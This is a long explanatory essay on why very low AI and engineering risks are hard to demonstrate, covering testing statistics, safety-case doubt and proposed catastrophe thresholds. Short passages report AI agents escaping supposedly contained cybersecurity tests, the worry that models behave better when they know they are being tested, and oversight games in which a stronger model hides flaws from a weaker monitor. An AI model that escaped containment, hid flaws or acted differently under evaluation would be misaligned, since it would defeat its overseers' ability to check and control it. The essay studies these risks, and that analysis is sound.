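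Suppose a system has completed *n* trials without failing, and each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of failure. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* consistent with this record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

**(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n***

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Mantel and Bryan did the same calculation for their 100 healthy mice but used 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 with about 4.6.

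| Target | Operation needed without a failure | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ per run, if a run lasts a day | 3 million runs | 8,200 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour, as for one aircraft failure condition | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |
| 10⁻⁶ per year | 3 million years | 3 million years |

A thousand copies running in parallel would cut the testing time for the aviation target to 342 years. That is a minimum, because a single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

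A system that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, it has a 5% chance of running for 3 billion hours without a failure. A system ten times safer has a 74% chance.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A million test drives on dry roads provide little evidence about driving on ice. And if a failure would be catastrophic, the tests have to take place where a failure does no harm, which makes them less like real use.

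### Why software engineers gave up on testing alone

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft and reactors. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a program that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

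Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined several shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, programmers removed six bugs from a program, and its chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At that rate, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

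Another shortcut is to test faster than real time, which can work for a system that makes few decisions. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure at the target rate is 1.3 years. For a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second, the wait at the same testing speed is still over a million years. Someone also has to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

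A third option is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 missions, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in 10 billion missions. But the teams may make the same mistakes, just as two mentors with the same training may. To confirm that the versions are independent at this level, testers would have to measure how often they fail together, which takes as long as the original test.

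Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what we should expect from a program that has not yet failed. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, a standard calculation gives it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To be confident about the next billion hours, we therefore need either a failure-free record much longer than a billion hours or some other kind of evidence.

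### What evidence from design can add

The other evidence usually comes from how engineers built the system. They may have followed a strict process, analyzed possible faults or proved that parts of the code are correct. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the system's operating record. Engineers state only the beliefs they can justify, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is below some level, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

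Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply this approach to a newly certified aircraft. Its chance of an accident on the next flight is at most

**confidence in the claim × claimed risk + doubt about the claim × worst risk if the claim is wrong**

Suppose engineers claim a risk of 10⁻⁹ per flight and are 99% confident in the claim. They are also sure that if the claim is wrong, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. The formula gives a risk of about 10⁻⁵ per flight, which is 10,000 times the claimed risk. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so proving an even lower figure with the same confidence would hardly help.

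Flights without accidents gradually lower this bound. After *n* of them, a risk far above 1/*n* is implausible because an accident would probably have happened already, and a risk far below 1/*n* adds little danger. The worst remaining possibility is therefore a risk of around 1/*n*, and in this example the bound falls to roughly 0.004/*n*.

By this calculation, about 3,700 accident-free flights bring the bound down to one in a million, whereas the rule of three would require three million flights. The two bounds aren't quite equivalent, since the first is an average over the engineers' uncertainty and the second is a 95% confidence limit. The reduction in flights depends on the engineers' initial confidence. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, engineers who are only 80% confident that the risk is below one in 100,000 need 1,000 accident-free missions to support a bound of one in 10,000.

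Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators could justify 99% confidence by studying how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and how badly. They mention the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where careful assessments failed. Aircraft and reactors have that kind of history, but there is hardly any for agents that learn by acting. A developer of such an agent could still use the method but would have to start with much more doubt.

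### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a useful test of these ideas because they cover long distances and their crashes are hard to hide. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. This follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

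Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. The same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

When Kalra and Paddock did this work, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock called for, but their figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the cars met that condition. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

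The evidence about injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its safety data for the first 170.7 million miles imply about 3 of the more serious crashes, compared with about 38 for human drivers. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, although Waymo chose the method of comparison.

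Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar pattern in an earlier, smaller dataset. According to their *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers first had to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, since companies report many that people wouldn't. They couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo disclosed its mileage.

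A comparison based on a handful of crashes is fragile. The newsletter Changing Lanes disputes a report that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries is 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. A single incident provides a third of the report's statistical evidence. If the rate comes from three crashes, leaving one out would lower the ratio from 1.5 to 1.

Matching human drivers is also a loose target by the standards of other industries. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 270 times the aviation limit for one failure condition. Waymo has driven 270 million miles, which is only about enough to test whether its cars match the human rate.

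### Trials of a system that no longer exists

These calculations assume that the system doesn't change during the test. Waymo's miles come from successive versions of its software, and in July 2026 the company was moving its sixth-generation system to a new model of car. Adding the miles together makes sense if each version is at least as safe as the last, but that needs its own evidence.

An agent that keeps learning makes the problem much worse. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies that update together once a day. Each version accumulates 24,000 hours of operation across all copies before the next one replaces it. If nothing goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound on that version's failure rate of about 1 in 8,000 per hour, 125,000 times the aviation limit. The next day, the company has to start again or argue that the update didn't make the agent more dangerous.

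Such an argument can still be useful. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao study how to combine a claim of improvement with statistical evidence without becoming overconfident. But an update that corrects one mistake may introduce another. Butler and Finelli note that if a program's failure rate changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately at each point in time, which takes even more tests than estimating a constant rate.

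The developer could instead test the learning process as a whole. Each trial would then be a complete run, starting from the agent's first decision. If each run lasts a century, the three million runs needed for a target of 10⁻⁶ would take 300 million years.

Low risk is easier to show in short simulated runs. Fiedler and colleagues did a million runs with the correct limit on the score function and saw no unsafe trials. By the rule of three, the average risk across their 100 test functions was therefore below 3 in a million per run. They did only 10,000 runs on each function, so for any one function they can only show that the risk was below 3 in 10,000. Both figures apply to the simulation, and He and colleagues warn that simulated tests can seriously underestimate real-world risk.

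### The chance that the argument is wrong

If testing can't reach one in a million, a developer might turn to a theorem that can. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is the probability of catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

**risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound + risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed**

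They imagine a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Bishop and colleagues' aircraft formula has the same structure, with a "worst risk" in place of an estimate.

Suppose a theorem limits a learning agent's risk of catastrophe to 10⁻⁶ when the theorem's assumptions hold. If there is a 1% chance that they fail, and a 1% risk of catastrophe when they do, failed assumptions contribute a risk of 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the theorem's figure. The table shows what happens if the designer improves one number at a time.

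| | Theorem's limit | Chance that assumptions fail | Risk if they fail | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Better theorem | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| More reliable assumptions | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Less harm if they fail | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.01% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Lowering the theorem's limit by a factor of a million achieves almost nothing. The designer gains much more by checking the theorem's assumptions, or by adding protection that still works when they are false, such as a shutoff switch that doesn't depend on the agent's model of the world.

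Nobody knows the true values of the second and third numbers. Ord and colleagues admit that we are unlikely ever to have accurate ones, but they think that even crude estimates should change how we read a very low risk figure. To make the estimates less crude, they divide an argument into three parts, each of which can go wrong:

- **The theory** is the general background knowledge, such as the laws of physics.
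- **The model** applies the theory to a particular case and leaves out details that seem not to matter.
- **The calculation** works out what the model implies.

For calculations, they suggest that an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per simple step is not unreasonable. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Mistakes in professional work can also go unnoticed for a long time. A bug in a widely used search routine in the programming language Java lasted nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

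Entire papers can also be flawed enough to be retracted. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database had been retracted, but by one statistical estimate, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher.

A computer can now check a proof, which removes most of the doubt about the calculation. The model is a bigger worry for learning agents. Engineers can't currently derive the limit that SafeOpt needs on the score function, and the mentor theorems assume a measure of unfamiliarity that nobody has built. Putting the chance that assumptions like these fail at 1% may be optimistic. But an assumption can be slightly false without causing harm. Ord and colleagues ask only that a model be "adequate", meaning accurate enough for the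 prediction it is used to make.

The objection that a flawed argument could overestimate a risk just as easily as underestimate it holds for moderate risks but not for very small ones. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, but it could be much higher.

Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt about a safety case. This is their reply to another objection, that no evidence could ever be good enough because every argument might be flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% when the arguments fail, then failed arguments add 10⁻⁶ to the total risk, compared with 10⁻⁴ for a single argument. Two theorems that both assume a safe mentor wouldn't count as independent.

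Many safety arguments also assume that an agent under test can't affect anything outside the test. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be contained, and Anthropic found that a configuration error had connected some of its tests to the internet. We can't estimate from these incidents how often containment fails, but they make it hard to defend a claim that containment has a one-in-a-million chance of failing without specific evidence about the setup.

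### Rare failures of language models

Developers of language models face the testing problem at a larger scale because many people use each model. Suppose a model answers 10,000 test questions without giving a dangerous answer. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is at most about 3 in 10,000. If users then ask 100 million similar questions, the test result is still consistent with up to 30,000 dangerous answers.

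In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a way to extrapolate from such tests. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model will respond harmfully, even if that probability is tiny. They then track how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add questions, and project the trend forward. They reported useful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

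Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have tried to estimate the probabilities of even rarer outputs, as low as one in a billion, in small language models. The methods that worked best search for inputs likely to trigger the output, then correct the estimate for having searched. These methods can reveal failures that random testing would miss. But the researchers had to specify exactly which inputs the model would receive and how often, and nobody can do that for a model the public uses.

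This kind of extrapolation has the same weakness as extrapolating from bug fixes, since a new type of failure may not follow the old trend. A capable model might also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants raised this concern at a workshop of 22 experts.

The workshop covered a broader task, which is to estimate how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm in society. An analyst typically divides a disaster into steps, estimates the probability of each one and combines them. Jackson and colleagues identify several reasons why the results can't yet support a claim of very low risk:

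- The catastrophes haven't happened, so analysts can't compare their predictions with outcomes, as an insurer can with floods.
- A model includes only the disasters that somebody thought of. Many current methods may therefore give a lower limit on the total risk, while a safety claim needs an upper one.
- Small changes in uncertain inputs can cause large changes in the result.
- Most models treat the steps as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at the others.

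Treating related steps as independent can greatly understate a risk. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If a single underlying ability determines all five steps, the attack could succeed once in ten attempts. Estimating these relationships takes a lot of data, because a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be related.

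Jackson and colleagues still think these models are useful. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but the same result for which safeguard would prevent the most. A government could use that shared result to decide what to fund, even though it couldn't use either model to show that the remaining risk is below one in a million.

### What regulators do without a number

Aviation regulators don't expect developers to prove by testing that software meets their one-in-a-billion limit. As Bishop and colleagues explain, developers of complex systems can instead rely on the thoroughness of their design and checking. The main software standard, DO-178C, assigns each program a level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could cause. Level A covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophe and has the strictest requirements. For example, tests must show that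 each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

An aviation software level, such as level A, describes how carefully people developed the software, so engineers can't use it in a calculation as if it meant a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. The approach has a good record in aviation, but it depends on written requirements that people can trace through the code. A neural network learns most of its behavior from data, so people can learn much less about what it will do from inspecting its code.

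Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that developers shouldn't give up entirely on quantifying software reliability, and shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case. Because it won't be practical in every case, standards are unlikely to require it. A developer who only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce the risk, and so fail to make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

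Regulators also limit the damage from a mistaken assessment. They monitor systems in service, investigate near misses and may allow only a small number of new machines at first. If 100 cars have a hidden flaw, a company can discover it with far fewer accidents than if it had released a million. This works less well when a single copy could cause a catastrophe.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements. For example, a reactor might have to withstand a specified accident, however unlikely that accident is. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the worst outcomes from AI, but they acknowledge that current models are too opaque for strong ones.

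Systems that learn after approval need a further rule, because they may soon differ from the version the regulator assessed. The owner may not even control the changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications rely on another company's model, which that company can update without notice.

One solution is to stop the learning before approval. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that covers only frozen models, which do not change in service. The developer can still collect data from flights and train a new version, but has to repeat the assurance process before using it. This makes the evidence about each version meaningful, but prevents the aircraft from learning during a flight.

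American medical regulation is more flexible. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for AI software, the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its X-ray-reading program on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the update only if the program still detects a certain share of tumors. Changes within the plan don't need a new application, but changes outside it generally do if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

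A plan like this could also cover an exploring agent by specifying which actions it may try and which tests it must pass before it gets more freedom. The FDA's approach is easiest to apply when the manufacturer can test an update on stored images before any patient depends on it. But an agent that can learn only by acting in the real world takes some of its risks before there is an updated version to test.

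## What limits have been proposed for AI, and on what grounds?

The main laws on catastrophic AI risk contain no numerical limit like those regulators set for reactors and aircraft. Researchers have proposed limits that differ enormously. The computer scientist Stuart Russell would allow at most a one-in-100-million chance of human extinction per year. In one version of an economic model by Charles Jones, a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable in exchange for 40 years of fast growth.

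### Russell's analogy with nuclear power

Russell co-wrote *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, whose theorem leaves the acceptable level of risk to the designer, but he has suggested a level in interviews. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes his reasoning: if we accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a question session, reports that he repeated the first of these figures in January 2026.

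Russell's nuclear figure is a thousand times stricter than the official US goal for core damage, which is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. A column by Koch reports him giving a different figure, one in a million. The table applies his reasoning to each starting point.

| Starting point | Chance of a meltdown per year | Extinction limit, 10 to 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, quoted by Whitworth | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |
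| Russell, reported by Koch | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| US core-damage goal | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |

Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in the three best-known accidents, or about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. Designers of some newer reactors calculate meltdown frequencies below one per million reactor-years, so Russell's figure looks more like an estimate for a modern design than a limit that regulators enforce.

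Deriving a limit for extinction from the limit for a meltdown also takes judgment. A common estimate is that Chernobyl will eventually have killed about 4,000 people. Extinction would kill two million times as many, so a limit lowered in proportion to deaths would be about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year, far below Russell's. With eight billion people alive, his limit allows between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year. It is best read as a minimum demand that extinction be at least ten times less likely than a meltdown. The exact number is debatable, but that minimum is hard to dispute.

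Russell told Whitworth that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. He was comparing his limit of one in 100 million per year with estimates from the people who build AI. Whitworth reports that Google's Sundar Pichai puts the chance of AI causing catastrophic harm to humanity at 10%, Elon Musk at 20% and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at 25%. Dividing 10% by Russell's limit gives ten million, which is above his range, but the comparison mixes units because the executives' estimates have no stated period.

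*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. That is about 1% per year, or a million times Russell's looser limit. Even if Hubinger's estimate is a thousand times too high, the risk is still a thousand times the limit. The exact limit would matter only if the real risk were tiny. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill each other.

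AI companies object that governments shouldn't impose any requirement about risk because the companies don't know how to comply with one. In the talk *AI*, Russell (2024) replies that nobody would accept this from the builders of nuclear plants or airplanes. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they keep eating the passengers. The breeders can't promise safety because they chose to breed birds and don't understand how the birds work.

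A company that can't estimate its risk can't claim that the risk is low. But Russell's limit would then effectively ban the most advanced systems. By the rule of three, showing by testing alone that the risk is below one in 100 million per year would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. Russell seems willing to accept this. According to Stellar Moments, he suggests that training huge opaque models may be the wrong way to build AI for people who need guarantees. His main dispute with the companies is therefore over who bears the burden of proof while the risk is unknown.

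NDTV reports that he asked governments to set different acceptable levels for different types of consequences. For example, an AI system that impersonates a human once a month might be tolerable.

By his own theorem, an agent meeting the extinction limit of one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century, would have to ask its mentor about 15% of its decisions, even in the simplest calculation.

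### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate their risk before they build superhuman AI, as the Los Alamos scientists did before the first atomic test. This risk, which he calls the Compton constant, is the probability that humans lose control of such a system.

Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, attempt part of this calculation. They treat a weaker AI's supervision of a stronger one as a game in which each side has an Elo rating, as in chess. They had language models play four such games. In one, the stronger model hides a security hole in a program and the weaker one has to find it. They then calculated how often supervision would succeed through a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. With a total gap of 400 Elo points between the weakest and strongest models, the calculated success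 rate was about 52% in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% in the other three.

Tegmark has put the Compton constant for a race to build such systems above 90%, but the experiments don't establish that. In chess, a 400-point gap gives the weaker player an expected score of about 9% by definition, so the low success rates partly reflect the choice of gap. The results also differed greatly between games, so they depend heavily on the task. Losing one of these games is also very different from losing control of the world, where people might have other protections.

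The proposal is still useful because it makes companies state their assumptions where others can criticize them. Tegmark hopes that if several companies published similar figures, governments would feel pressure to agree on common rules. But calculating a risk doesn't settle how much risk to accept. Compton needed a separate number for that, which he seems to have made up.

### Limits on expected harm

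*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold is the highest level of risk that is acceptable. For example, a developer might be required to ensure that a model does not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability that a model must not have unless the company adds safeguards.

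Risk thresholds address what people care about, but nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A model's capabilities are easier to test, but a capability threshold is arbitrary unless someone has worked out how much harm the capability would cause. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

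Suppose a company will accept at most ten extra expected deaths a year from one kind of attack. It thinks 50 groups a year will attempt it, and that a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. The company's AI model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 10 / (50 × 1,000), or 1 in 5,000. The capability threshold is the level of help that would raise it by that much. If the company is wrong by a factor of ten about the number of groups, this limit is wrong by a factor of ten too.

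In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with real threats. They wanted minimum thresholds that every company could share and outsiders could check.

**Cyberattacks.** The analysis starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI. By this calculation, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. The analysis compares that with $1 billion, a figure taken from American state laws. To get below it, a company would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of what public access would allow.

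Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They also compare different kinds of quantities: the laws refer to $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, about 73% of which comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. Many small crimes can therefore push total expected harm over a limit even if no catastrophe is likely. The calculation also ignores AI's help to defenders. If that help canceled out all the harm from those common crimes, about $18 billion would remain, so their conclusion that the expected harm from public access exceeds $1 billion is more reliable than the total itself. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of the damage from existing cybercrime, and a government might reasonably tolerate more in return for the model's benefits.

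They propose requiring extra safeguards once a model can sometimes complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network within a fixed computing budget. This threshold doesn't use the dollar figures. No model had completed the attack before 2026. In April of that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The threshold is easy to check, but it marks where a new ability appeared. Koessler and colleagues recommended deriving thresholds from an acceptable level of harm, which nobody did here.

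Anterola and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to set a threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them or how often they succeed. The most relevant tests measure how much a model helps people plan the whole process. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and came without margins of error, so the difference may be noise. An earlier trial by the research organization RAND, using older models, found no significant effect.

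They sketch a future threshold that would apply if AI at least doubled an attacker's chance of success, even under fairly pessimistic assumptions, by helping with the hardest steps. Whether the resulting risk is acceptable also depends on the attacker's initial chance of success, because doubling a 1 in 100 chance adds 10,000 times as much risk as doubling a one-in-a-million chance.

**AI that speeds up AI research.** Faster progress could worsen many dangers at once, but there is no historical precedent for estimating the harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore looked for common ground in the companies' existing thresholds. They propose setting the limit where a model makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. At five times the trend, three months would bring 15 months of ordinary progress, a year more than usual.

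METR (November 2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, which would fall well short of the proposed limit. Yet Anthropic said in an amended securities filing the same month that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. A shared threshold that requires three months of measured acceleration would be triggered later than one that allows for forecasts.

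### Growth against extinction

A limit on harm doesn't account for what people would gain by accepting the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Jones models both the risk and the gain. Jones asks how long people should keep using AI if it makes consumption grow by 10% a year but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

The answer depends on *v*, the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Jones starts with *v* = 6. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

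**growth rate > yearly extinction risk × *v***

At the start, *v* is 6, and 10% is greater than 1% × 6, so people use the AI. As they get richer, another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. They stop using the AI when *v* reaches 10, because 1% × 10 equals 10%.

How quickly *v* rises depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

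| γ | Value of doubling consumption for someone twice as rich | Years of AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much | 4.5 | 1.6 times higher | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much | 2.4 | 1.3 times higher | 2% |

Even with the same growth, yearly risk and initial value of life, the acceptable total risk varies from 2% to 33%. The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2% instead of 1%, people would never start, because the risk multiplied by the value of life (2% × 6) would exceed the 10% growth.

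When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth can't justify a large risk, because the benefit of extra consumption has a ceiling. Jones finds that the justifiable risk is much larger if AI also helps people live longer. With γ = 2, a death rate of 1% a year, future years discounted at 1%, and 2% growth without AI, an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would be worth a one-time extinction risk of about 7%. If it also halved the death rate, the figure would rise to about 30%, because people would be risking their lives for longer lives, which don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

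These cut-offs assume a choice between using the AI and doing without it. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones considers paying to make AI safer. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person. Spending a large share of national income on safety can therefore make sense even for people who care only about those now alive, if the spending works. Someone who would accept a 4% risk when the only alternative is no AI needn't accept it when a year's delay or a costly safeguard would halve it. The British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable follows the same logic.

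### Roulette or surgery

Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell has compared the AI race to Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects that comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without it.

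Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. On average, they have about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence ended aging and disease, they might live another 1,400 years, which is roughly the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, developing it increases life expectancy as long as

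**(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40**

which holds for any *p* below about 97%.

Even when the risk is below the 97% cut-off, he argues that people should wait if waiting would reduce it enough. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the population, and each year of delay means that they miss the benefit. If the risk today is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to below about 19.4%. If safety research is progressing quickly, people should wait, but at most until the risk falls below about 0.75%. After that, another year of delay would do more harm than good, even if it removed the rest of the risk. If the research has stalled, they should go ahead at any risk up to the cut-off. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when safety work can progress fastest.

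The 97% cut-off depends largely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to everyone's life, the cut-off would fall to 33%. It would also vary with age. For the same 20-year gain, someone with 5 years left would accept a risk of up to 80%, but someone with 60 years left would accept only 25%. If ordinary medicine is going to end aging anyway, there is less to gain from developing superintelligence quickly.

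The decision to exclude future people matters even more. Kent assumed that 10¹⁷ people could live in the future, each for 100 years. If their lives count fully and superintelligence wouldn't otherwise affect them, extinction would prevent about 10¹⁹ years of life, while the extra years for people alive now come to about 10¹³. The cut-off then falls from 97% to about one in a million. No experiment can settle which cut-off is right, because the answer depends on whether preventing someone's existence is a loss.

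The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. Even if superintelligence raised average life expectancy, many people might not want to take the gamble or have anyone else take it for them.

### What the rules in force require

None of the main laws and company policies states how likely a catastrophe may be.

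| Rule | What it limits or defines | Probability of catastrophe stated |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar definition | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Requires developers to set measurable risk tiers and justify what they accept | None |
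| OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies | Name capabilities that call for safeguards | None |
| Anthropic policy | Names capabilities, but none for cyberattacks as of February 2026 | None |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. Anterola and colleagues point out that a company can face penalties for breaking its own framework, but no shared threshold applies to all companies. The law's definition of catastrophic risk uses a figure of 50 deaths, similar to the British criterion for societal risk, which also starts at 50. The British criterion also specifies a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year, while California's definition requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

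New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and brought the act close to California's. New York's act is due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define tiers for each risk, such as levels of a model's ability to help with biological weapons. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The tiers may include probabilities but don't have to. The company must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and hold back the model if the risk isn't acceptable. The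 code comes closer to a real limit than the American laws do, because it requires a decision about whether the risk is acceptable, but the company still proposes the standard.

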